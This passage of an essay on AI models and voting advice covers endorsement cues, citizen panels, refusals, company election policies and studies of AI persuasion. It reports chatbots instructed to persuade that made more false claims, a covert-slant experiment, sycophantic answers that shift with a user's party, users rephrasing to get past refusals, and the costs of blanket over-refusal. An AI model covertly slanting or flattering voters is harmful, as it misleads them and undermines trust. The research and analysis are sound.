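An exit-poll experiment at the city's 2011 mayoral election had less encouraging results. In it, 1,593 voters chose between pairs of leading candidates, some after being told whom the parties had endorsed. Among Democrats who weren't told, support for the more progressive candidate was 28 points higher when that candidate was slightly closer to the voter's views than when the rival was much closer. Among Democrats who saw the endorsements, the difference was only 16 points, as many of them followed their party even when its choice didn't suit them. Independents' choices also became less tied to their views, with the difference falling from 45 points to 25.

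The two experiments measured success differently, so they may conflict less than they seem to. The people in the exit poll had also just voted, and many could evidently match candidates to their views without help, so an endorsement could displace a better way of choosing. The 2018 voters who got no information were close to guessing, so endorsements could hardly make their choices worse. If this explains the different results, an assistant should lead with endorsements only when it has little other information. When it knows the candidates' positions, it should present them alongside the endorsements.

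### Users assume that unfamiliar groups agree with them

Pennsylvania's Republicans apparently knew, or learned from the campaign, what the liberal group stood for, but voters often don't know this about interest groups. In *Heuristic Projection*, Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023) asked 3,178 Americans how liberal or conservative interest groups were, using groups drawn from the 45 that had raised the most campaign money. About 40% of answers were "don't know" and another 15% were the midpoint of the scale. People were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal.

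In the other answers, liberals most often rated the groups as liberal, moderates as moderate and conservatives as conservative, although everyone was judging the same 45 groups. The researchers call this heuristic projection, meaning that people assume an unfamiliar group shares their own views.

Broockman and colleagues showed people a real group's score for their own member of Congress, such as 100 out of 100 from an environmental organization, then asked how the member had voted on eight or nine bills. They surveyed 3,958 people in 2018 and repeated the survey with 3,892 in 2020. In 2018, people who saw no score guessed 68% of votes correctly, probably because they knew the member's party. Seeing a relevant group's score made people 0.3 percentage points less accurate in 2018, which could easily be chance, and 1.7 points more accurate in 2020.

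The scores changed what people believed, but in the wrong way. In the first survey, people who saw a high score thought their representative agreed with them on about a third of a bill more than people who saw a low score did. In the second, high scores also raised support for the representative, by about a seventh of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. This happened even when the group opposed the voter's own position, so a supporter of gun control could like her representative more after seeing a high score from a gun rights group. People who answered every political knowledge question correctly responded in much the same way.

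People in these surveys saw one score with no explanation, and a campaign may give them more information. Broockman and colleagues cite other experiments in which people drew the right conclusion after learning something about the group. This is encouraging because assistants can add such a description whenever they name a group. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time and 40% of users read it backwards. By the earlier formula for misread cues, 58% of users choose correctly. If one line about the group's aims halves the share who misread the cue, 74% choose correctly.

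An assistant should explain what a group wants unless the user has shown that she knows. Even well-known groups may need explaining, because many people couldn't say where the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, or the Chamber of Commerce stands politically. The explanation should be next to the group's name, so that users who won't open a link still see it.

Sometimes the assistant can skip the group. In a separate project, the same researchers told some people how their representative had voted, which had very large effects on support. If a user asks about pesticides and the senator has voted on a pesticide bill, the vote is a better answer than an environmental group's score.

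### Statements by panels of voters

Oregon has tried to create a cue that voters don't have to interpret. Its Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 20 to 24 voters, randomly selected to resemble the electorate, to study one ballot measure for four or five days. They question both campaigns and outside experts, then write a page with the main facts and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this page in the official pamphlet it mails to voters.

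In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, Gastil (2014) argues that voters who rely on a shortcut should at least follow people like themselves who have studied the question. Voters have to allow for an endorser's interest in the result. The members of a randomly selected panel share no such interest, although they depend on the experts and advocates who appear before them.

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 such panels in five states, with 10,872 voters. Each experiment randomly varied what people read, then tested them on factual claims about the measure. About 60% of those who saw a panel's statement picked the right answer, compared with 44% of those who didn't, though elsewhere the researchers report a gain of about 10 points. Statements improved average accuracy on 12 of the 13 measures. Democrats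 and Republicans gained about equally.

Part of that gain came from comparing the statement with no information. The statement's advantage over the state's official guide was smaller, at 50% correct versus 44%. Adding the statement to the official guide raised the percentage correct from 49% to 60%. Of the 69 factual claims that enough people had answered, readers did better on 33 and worse on three. With so many claims tested, those three could be due to chance.

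The experiments measured knowledge, so they can't show that readers voted more in line with their values. Still, an assistant that finds a panel's statement should link to it, quote it briefly and explain who wrote it. People with more faith in citizens' ability to talk through problems learned more from the statements, so blending one into the assistant's own summary might lose some of the benefit. Most ballot measures have no such statement, and an assistant can't replace one by writing a page in the same style, because the panel's statement comes from four days of questioning by 20 voters.

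### A measure with two endorsers and two opponents

For most measures, the available cues are which groups support or oppose them. Suppose a city votes on Measure T, which would raise the sales tax by half a cent per dollar to fund transit. The bus drivers' union and the chamber of commerce support it. A taxpayers' association and a bus riders' group oppose it. The user takes the bus to work, wants it to come more often and would pay a modest tax for that.

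Counting endorsements gives her a tie. To learn more, she has to ask how surprising each group's position is. A union that supports all transit spending would support this measure whether or not it was good for her. For each group, she can estimate the chance that it would take its position if the measure were good for her, then divide that by the chance that it would do so if the measure were bad for her. A ratio above 1 favors a yes vote, one below 1 favors a no vote, and one close to 1 means she learns almost nothing.

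| Group and position | Past behavior | Chance if T is good for her | Chance if T is bad for her | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' union, for | Backs nearly all transit spending | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Chamber of commerce, for | Opposes most taxes | 40% | 15% | 2.67 |
| Taxpayers' association, against | Opposes nearly all taxes | 90% | 98% | 0.92 |
| Riders' group, against | Backs most transit spending | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

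If she starts with even odds and the groups decided independently, she can multiply the four ratios to get odds of 0.65, or a 39% chance that the measure is good for her. The union and the taxpayers' association hardly affect the result. The other two groups matter more because they broke with their usual positions, and the riders' group, whose aims are closest to hers, matters most.

An assistant won't have such percentages and shouldn't invent them for a user. But it can look up how each group has acted before and describe the pattern in words:

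> Measure T would add half a cent per dollar to the sales tax. About two-thirds of the money would go to a new rail line and the rest to buses. Four groups signed the arguments in the official voter guide. The bus drivers' union, which wants more routes and jobs, supports the measure, as it has every transit tax since 2010. The chamber of commerce, which represents employers, opposed four of the last five local taxes but supports this one, saying the rail line would help people get to work downtown. The taxpayers' association, which wants lower taxes, opposed all five and opposes this one too. The riders' group, which wants cheaper, more frequent buses, supported the last three transit measures but opposes this one, saying it spends too little on buses. The chamber and the riders' group both departed from their usual positions, so their reasons are probably the most useful to read. The largest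 donor to the yes campaign is a rail construction company.

The reply doesn't tell her how to vote. Someone who drives downtown and wants less traffic could read it and reasonably vote yes. It does take a position on which signals are informative, but anyone can check that position against the groups' past endorsements. If the chamber and the union negotiated their support together, the assistant should say so, because the second endorsement then adds less information.

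Some real cues are as uninformative as the union's. Broockman and colleagues found that the National Association of Police Organizations gave positive ratings to essentially every sitting member of Congress. A candidate can truthfully advertise such a rating, and a voter who doesn't know how common they are will think it sets the candidate apart. An assistant that mentions the rating should also say how many politicians received a positive one.

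### Choosing the groups and flagging exceptions

If the user names groups, the assistant should start with those. If she doesn't, the assistant needs a rule for choosing groups that it would apply to any measure. The people who signed the official arguments are a good starting point, and campaign finance filings show who is paying for each side. For candidates, the assistant can use groups whose members or expertise relate to the office's work, such as tenants' and landlords' associations for a rent board.

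Taylor asked for a list of progressive guides, and the assistant should provide it. But requests for groups of one political leaning need some care. David Rand, the Cornell researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to mirror users' biases. The assistant could add one line if a group outside the list has raised an objection Taylor would probably care about, such as a disciplinary finding against a judge whom all the guides support.

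The assistant shouldn't force its lists of supporters and opponents to equal length. If 20 established groups support a measure and two oppose it, showing two from each side would hide a useful fact. But bare counts are easy to inflate. IVN, a political news site, describes a March 2026 debate about printing endorsements on ballots, in which critics asked what would stop groups from selling endorsements or wealthy donors from manufacturing them. An assistant faces the same problem without an election office to settle disputes. When a group has no record before the current campaign, the assistant should name its funders instead of treating it as an independent voice.

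Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally draw on a curated, verified database instead of the open web. Endorsements are well suited to such a database because each is a short public fact with a date and a source.

If a candidate departs from a label, the assistant should state the exception in the same sentence as the label, as in "The teachers' union endorsed her, although she voted against its pay bill in 2025." Users could easily miss the exception if it came three paragraphs later. Dancey and Sheagley's findings suggest that people who follow politics need the warning most.

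An assistant should treat scores the same way. Like a party loyalty score, a group's rating can hide a politician's disagreement with the group on the one subject the user asked about. The group may also have left that subject out of its scorecard, in which case the rating is very little evidence of the politician's position on it.

### Whether choosing the cues is a recommendation

Someone who decides which groups a voter hears from can steer her without naming a candidate. In the Measure T example, leaving out the riders' group raises the chance that the measure is good for her from 39% to 72%. Leaving out the chamber of commerce instead lowers it to about 20%. Everything in the shortened list could still be true, as with a summary that leaves out an issue.

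Advice from groups can also decide the outcome of real votes. Rogers and Middleton studied a political committee's mailings in Oregon in 2008, in an experiment covering about 18% of the state's households. Their results suggest that two initiatives would have passed without the campaign against them. An assistant that regularly cited one such committee and overlooked its opponents could also shift votes, because the same omission would affect many users.

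Supporters of this kind of reply can answer that anyone can inspect the choice of groups. If the riders' group, which opposed Measure T, asks the assistant about the measure and the answer leaves it out, it can complain. A user who distrusts all four groups can ask for others. But when a chatbot simply recommends a yes vote, nobody can tell which consideration it left out.

That answer holds only if the company publishes its rule for choosing groups and the assistant mentions the rule in its reply. Otherwise the riders' group might never learn that the assistant had omitted it for some users and included it for others. Publishing the rule doesn't make the choice neutral. Choosing the signers of the official arguments, for instance, favors groups the campaigns thought would look good in the pamphlet. But critics can see that bias and argue for a better rule.

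Cues and recommendations with a published matching rule are both open, but cues also let the user rely on a judgment she may be able to make without research. She may not know what a rail line costs, but she may have dealt with the drivers' union for years and have a view on whether to trust it.

Some users have no such group. *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom* (Burnett and McCubbins, 2013) examined three ballot measures and found that voters made only limited use of endorsements. Someone who has never heard of any of the four groups gets little from a list of who supports Measure T. The assistant would help her more by telling her that most of the money goes to rail.

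## Declining to choose and handing the decision back

An assistant can decline to choose and tell the user that the decision is hers. There are several ways to decline, and some leave her much better off than others, even though declining looks like the most cautious reply.

### Four ways of holding back

Suppose a user asks whom to vote for in a mayoral race. The assistant could refuse to discuss the subject. In 2024, Google had Gemini decline to answer questions about elections and suggest a Google search instead. The other replies in the table continue the conversation.

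| Reply | What the assistant might say | What the user has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the subject | "I can't discuss elections." | At most a link |
| Refusing the final choice | "Here is how the candidates differ. I won't name one." | Facts she still has to weigh |
| Withholding its own opinion | "I don't take sides, but Ortiz is closest to the priorities you gave me." | A match she can question |
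| Asking for criteria | "Which matters more to you, more housing or more police?" | A question she can answer in seconds |

Refusing to make the final choice is different from withholding an opinion, though people often confuse the two. A travel agent can tell a customer which hotel is closest to the beach without revealing where he would stay himself. Similarly, an assistant can match a voter with a candidate while keeping any preference of its own out of the answer. So a company that wants an impartial assistant doesn't have to forbid it to name candidates.

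*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that an answer on a controversial topic is neutral when as many people as possible on each side agree that it fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree is the same on both sides. Suppose 15% of each side would accept a refusal to discuss rent control, while 70% of each side would accept a full account of the arguments. Both replies treat the sides equally, but the refusal fails because more people on each side would accept the full account.

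An unconditional endorsement also does badly by this standard, because the other candidate's supporters will object. A conditional answer, such as "Ortiz if you mainly want more housing, Webb if you mainly want more police", could satisfy both camps if each accepts the description of its candidate. The standard is harder to apply to a race like California's, with 61 candidates for governor, because nobody could poll every candidate's supporters about every answer.

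### What the companies say they want

OpenAI used to try to keep ChatGPT from recommending candidates or voicing political preferences, "even when asked explicitly", according to a November 2024 update to its election policy (OpenAI, 2024). In the month before that year's American election, about a million ChatGPT replies to practical questions directed users to CanIVote.org, a voting information site.

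OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) doesn't repeat the rule. The company now promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control", and says it designs the model not to nudge people by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints. "By default" implies that a user can ask for something else, such as the best case for one party. It is less clear whether a user can ask it to name a candidate, because omitting the rule doesn't amount to permission.

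OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organized around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

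*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations a user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

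Applied to voting, this counts against an assistant that remembers a user is a Democrat and fills in her ballot accordingly. It also counts against one that refuses to tell her which candidate matches her views because it thinks she should do her own research, since that overrules her too. A tired voter who just wants a name is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

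OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contains red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. In them, OpenAI promised not to let its models be used for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". That passage is mainly about manipulation and exclusion, often on a large scale, and reading it as a ban on answering one voter's question would be a stretch. OpenAI also gave political debate as an example of where it needs a default, because neutrality can conflict with helping users explore ideas freely. It preferred defaults that users can override.

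Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) that it wants Claude's answers on politics to help people "reach their own conclusions". It trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigor, and reinforces this with instructions on political neutrality in every Claude.ai app conversation.

Claude's constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people of every party and keeps personal opinions out of the work. By default, Claude shouldn't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its view, it can decline to give one while acknowledging that it has one. It can still compare candidates by a user's own criteria.

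In Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks about the water board may not want a civics lesson, just as someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson. But Anthropic also wants people's trust in a source to depend on how reliable it is, which is difficult in politics because voters almost never find out whether they received good advice. A voter can more safely rely on an assistant for candidates' records, which outsiders can check, than for a recommendation based on priorities she never stated.

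Google's products handle elections differently. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found in June that Google's default search still left out AI-written content on elections, while Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode answered election questions. He found no clear election policy at xAI, the company behind Grok, and cited a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would readily endorse candidates.

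### What users get when they ask again

An assistant that declines to choose will often choose once the user rephrases the question. Chris Johnson got ChatGPT to name a candidate by telling it to go by voting histories, and Mia Taylor got Claude to name one by asking about strategy. Johnson's follow-up added a way to judge the candidates, and Taylor's added a goal.

Researchers at Convovo, a design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%.

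The models' picks depended somewhat on the district or its candidates, but a user could have predicted them much better from the choice of model than from the race. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%), and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65%). The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, but this adds little, because they favored opposite parties so heavily that they could hardly have agreed in more than 11%.

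OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface, and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton results support this, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright when the Princeton researchers asked through users' own accounts. But they didn't order it to stop hedging, so the difference may come partly from the wording of the question.

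OpenAI's reply also points to a weakness in restraint that depends on instructions in a company's own app, since another developer can build a voting tool on the same model without those instructions. Anthropic also relies partly on such instructions. The Dutch voting site keus.nl ran on Claude, and its creator had to decide how the site would behave.

Direct requests for a choice seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly one election conversation in 50, someone asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* similarly found that users got information from Claude rather than recommendations.

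Pew counted people while Anthropic counted conversations, which may be why Pew's survey seems to show much more demand for help with choosing. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice once may have asked it 20 factual questions first.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A rule against choosing therefore matters most in races where voters have the least information.

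### Why an assistant might hold back

Convovo's results show how one-sided an assistant's influence could be if it named candidates to anyone who asked. Suppose 10,000 voters tell the same assistant nothing about themselves and follow its advice, and that without it they would have split evenly. If it names one party's candidate to 97% of them, that candidate gets a lead of 9,400 votes, even though a fact-checker might find no error in any of the answers.

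The company that trained the assistant also has a stake in the result, because the winners may later regulate the company. Newspapers have interests too, but they publish their endorsements.

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't entitle anyone to rule. An assistant doesn't rule its users, who can ignore its recommendations, so his argument doesn't make political advice illegitimate. The argument becomes more relevant if millions of people follow one assistant out of habit, because its owner would then have a good deal of power over elections without any voter's consent.

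A second reason for restraint is that users have authority over their own goals. An accountant knows more than his client about pensions, but he can't tell her whether to value an early retirement over a bigger house. An assistant that names a candidate without knowing what the voter wants makes that kind of decision for the voter.

Some philosophers think people should be wary of deferring on moral questions even to a reliable adviser. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts a moral view on another person's word may hold a true belief without understanding why it is true. A voter who opposes the death penalty only because an assistant does couldn't defend her vote or recognize an exception. This is a good reason not to give users ready-made positions on the death penalty, but a much weaker reason to withhold advice about a water district, where people may all want safe, cheap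 water and disagree only about pipes.

Voters who judge for themselves also protect one another from mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in the 18th century. If one option is better, and each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55% chance of choosing it, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If everyone instead follows one adviser who is right 80% of the time, each voter is right more often, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

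Even if only 100 of the 1,001 voters follow the adviser, the majority's accuracy falls to about 87%, because when the adviser is wrong, the other 901 usually can't outvote those 100. An assistant would do less harm than this in a real election, because real voters are less independent than Condorcet's and many already share errors, such as favoring the incumbent. Many elections also have no option that is better for everyone.

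Taking part in politics may also teach people something, as John Stuart Mill argued in the 19th century. But a refusal has this benefit only if the user then thinks about the race herself, and she may close the app instead.

### What a refusal costs

A user who gets no answer falls back on whatever shortcut she would have used without the assistant. Suppose the assistant could give her the correct vote 80% of the time by matching candidates to her stated priorities. If it refuses, a well-informed voter who would have got 75% of her votes right on her own loses 5 percentage points of accuracy. A voter who would have guessed between two candidates loses 30. Atkinson and Saproza's predictions for Gemini had the same pattern.

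When an assistant refuses at first but will help if asked a well-chosen follow-up, the people who know least are probably also the least able to ask one. Chris Johnson knew that legislators have voting histories an assistant could look up. Taylor knew that progressive groups publish guides and that a top-two primary calls for strategy. A first-time voter who reads "I can't tell you how to vote" may not realize that a different question would get her most of what she wanted.

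An assistant that refuses to choose can still affect the result. The users it turns away may pick the first name on the ballot, which helps whoever is listed first, or the name they recognize, which helps the incumbent. A company can fairly say that it isn't responsible for how people vote after it declines to advise them, but a designer who wants to know whether users vote well still has to consider those votes.

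A user can also take her question to another assistant. If ChatGPT won't name a candidate and Grok will, some of the most determined users will switch to Grok. A strict rule at one company therefore limits AI's influence on elections less than it appears to.

Companies have their own reasons to keep their assistants from refusing to discuss politics. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model when they measure political bias, but he doubts that refusing is a sign of bias. An assistant that discussed only one party's candidates would be biased, but one that refuses to discuss any candidates is unhelpful rather than biased.

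### Aims for citizens, means for experts

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano suggests a way to decide which part of a judgment belongs to the voter. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argues that citizens should choose the aims society pursues, including how to trade one aim against another, but don't need to master the details of policy. Politicians, officials and experts can then work out the means, and citizens remain in charge as long as those people pursue the aims citizens chose.

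By this division, the assistant should hand back the aims and the trade-offs between them, and do as much of the rest as the evidence allows. Telling a voter to do her own research leaves her to work out the means, such as what a sales tax will do to bus service, which she is badly placed to do. Naming a candidate without asking her anything is also a mistake, because the assistant has then chosen her aims.

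Choosing a candidate is mostly a question of means. Once a voter has said what she wants, the assistant can use the candidates' records, the powers of the office and the polls to judge which candidate is most likely to achieve it. Christiano's division between aims and means therefore supports recommending a candidate based on her aims, and gives no general reason to withhold a name.

Christiano's experts work under conditions that an assistant lacks, though. They argue with one another in public, and politicians who ignore citizens' aims can lose the next election. A user in a private chat hears from only one adviser, and nobody can vote it out. In a 2012 essay on experts and citizens, Christiano proposes using expert opinion to exclude policies that depend on claims few experts accept, and leaving the public to decide among the others. An assistant can do something similar by rejecting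 a claim that hardly any economist believes and presenting a real dispute among economists as unsettled.

### When aims and means are mixed

People rarely state their aims separately from their means. A user might write, "I want to be tougher on theft. Should I vote yes on the measure that raises penalties?" She may want longer sentences for their own sake, because she thinks thieves deserve them, or she may want less theft and assume that longer sentences will reduce it.

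An assistant can ask whether she would still want longer sentences if they didn't reduce theft. If she would, the measure gives her what she wants, and she mainly needs to know what it costs and whom it covers. If she wouldn't, she needs a forecast of its effect on theft. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does, so the measure may reduce theft less than she hopes.

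For an imaginary measure of this kind, the assistant might reply:

> Would you want longer sentences for theft even if they didn't reduce it? If so, a yes vote fits your view. The state expects the measure to cost about $40 million a year, mostly for prisons. If you mainly want less theft, the case for voting yes is weaker, because the chance of being caught usually deters people more than the length of the sentence. Supporters say longer sentences would also keep repeat offenders off the streets. That could prevent some thefts, but it's hard to say how many.

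The question comes before the evidence because reading about deterrence first might lead her to adopt an aim she didn't have. She can still change her mind when she sees the downsides. The reply also covers both possible answers, so it is useful even if she never writes back.

The same question is also useful when a user objects to the means a measure uses. Suppose another measure would let police search cars without a warrant to prevent theft. A user who would oppose it however many thefts it prevented values protection from such searches for its own sake. The assistant shouldn't keep citing theft statistics as if she had failed to understand them.

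Some users will say that they want thieves punished and theft reduced, but don't know which matters more. The assistant can't settle that with more research, but it can make the trade-off concrete, for instance by asking whether they would spend $40 million to prevent one theft in a hundred. If they still can't say, either answer is defensible.

### A user who says "just pick"

Suppose a user photographs a ballot with 20 races and answers the assistant's first question with "just pick". If she described her values earlier in the conversation, she probably wants the assistant to stop asking and apply them. Refusing at that point would not protect anyone's autonomy, so the assistant should name the closest match in each race where it has evidence and briefly say which of her priorities decided it.

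If the voter has said nothing about herself, the assistant can ask the question that would settle her vote in the most races. On a ballot with party labels, that is usually whether she normally votes for one party. Her answer may settle a dozen races, and the assistant can then concentrate on candidates whose positions differ from their party's and on races without labels.

She may refuse to answer that as well. She is entitled to let someone else decide her vote, and plenty of people vote as a spouse or a union suggests. But the assistant doesn't have to decide for her. A husband who picks for his wife influences one ballot, while an assistant that picks for one such user will pick for all of them, probably with the same lean.

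It can still make her choices very quick:

> I don't know what you want, so any names I picked would reflect my priorities instead of yours. For mayor, Ortiz is the better fit if you mainly want more housing, and Webb is if you mainly want more police. For school board, Lin is the better fit if you want to keep the small schools open, and Adeyemi is if you'd rather merge them and hire more teachers. I found nothing that separates the two candidates for judge. You can leave that race blank, and the rest of your ballot will still count.

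This takes her a few seconds per race. The assistant has some influence over her choice because it decides which difference between the candidates matters most, but she can see the difference and ignore it.

If she says she doesn't care who wins, she could leave the race blank or toss a coin. A coin toss is fairer than a model's default, though suggesting one may sound flippant. If the 10,000 voters who followed one assistant had tossed coins instead, one side would typically have led by about 100 votes among them, and if they had all left the race blank, neither side would have gained a lead.

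The assistant should change its answer when a user tells it something new about what she wants, not because she has asked three times. If it gives in to persistence, only stubborn users get names, and those names still have nothing to do with what they want.

The assistant also shouldn't lecture her about civic duty or claim to be unable to choose. Convovo's test suggests the underlying models can name a candidate in almost any race. It would be more honest for the assistant to say "I won't pick until I know what you want," and she would then know what to type next.

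## Testing for slant, flattery and effects on votes

A summary, a recommendation, a list of endorsements or even a refusal can push a user toward a candidate, and a user who won't check is unlikely to notice. The push may come from slant, where the assistant favors the same side whoever is asking. It may also come from sycophancy, where the assistant tells users what they seem to want to hear, as Adam Johnson suspected ChatGPT of doing. An evaluator has to look for the two separately, because sycophancy pushes users in different directions depending on the views they already seem to hold.

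### What chatbots can do when told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant of a set position, using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. The simplest instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can". Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

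The average version moved opinions by 9.4 points, and about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Requiring models to supply information worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

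The instruction to supply facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A typical conversation therefore contained nine or ten false claims instead of about two, presumably because the model ran out of accurate facts that supported its case. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a Llama model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

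*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study published in Nature in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. It was told to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. Support for the candidate it promoted rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

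A shift in support doesn't have to change a vote, as Felix Simon of Oxford University points out in heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*. Someone whose support for Trump rises from 15 to 18 will still vote for Harris. The larger effect in Massachusetts may be a better guide to what happens when people hand over their judgment, which is more common in low-profile contests. Most Americans already had firm views on Harris and Trump, but probably far fewer had them on psychedelics.

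None of this shows what an assistant does when nobody has told it to persuade. The researchers chose which way each chatbot argued, and chatbots with opposite instructions moved people in opposite directions. The researchers also recruited people for political conversations that most would never have started. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

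The experiments suggest how an assistant could sway a user by accident. The models persuaded mostly by supplying relevant facts, which a helpful summary also does. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These experiments can't establish whether that rate holds for an uneven summary. If it does, a summary with six more favorable facts about an incumbent than about her challenger would shift users almost 2 points toward the incumbent, even if every fact were true.

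### Slant that users don't notice

A company could also instruct its assistant to quietly favor one side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from three states. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

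Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the two effects would amount to roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

The quiet approach failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The arguments people did see also had little effect, perhaps because a remark of about 50 words in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore.

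These results are reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into a conversation about household budgets, but less so about hand-offs, because a user who asks how to vote has raised the subject herself. A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to a hand-off. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced view of it and others a more favorable one. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The immediate effect was about five times that of the eight weeks of hints, although the subject was different.

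User complaints would have been unlikely to expose the slant on basic income. Compared with other participants, people with the slanted chatbot rated it only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and they trusted it about as much. They were slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend.

Warning users about a chatbot's political bias can make its corrections less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison studied conversations in which a chatbot argued against misconceptions. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no warning. It fell by 0.86 points, over a quarter less, among those who received the stronger of two messages about the model's political bias.

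An evaluator has better ways to find slant than a user does. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes covert political bias as uneven treatment of comparable topics, for example when a model adds caveats to only one side's case. A single answer rarely reveals this, because the caveat may be reasonable. An evaluator can compare the answer with the reply to a mirror-image question, or with the reply another user gets to the same question.

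### Answers that change with the user

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that models gave to different users during the campaign. From July to November 2024, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day. The questions were 22 versions of each of 573 basic questions, and some versions began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

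The researchers used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between answers on a scale from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (no similarity). Answers to users who differed only in identity were around 0.08 apart on average. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed the most and GPT-4's mostly changed the least, while GPT-4o's changed especially strongly with the user's party.

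These distances can't show whether anybody was misled. A harmless change of wording can add as much distance as a missing fact, and some models' answers to the same question varied from day to day. In a more informative example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate, and it said more about the ideas of the user's own party. It told a self-described Democrat about support for Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance for everyone. Its answer to a self-described Republican left that out and mentioned health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits.

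The models all predate July 2024, and none of the questions were requests for voting advice. The more recent Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory found only a slight shift toward the user's own party.

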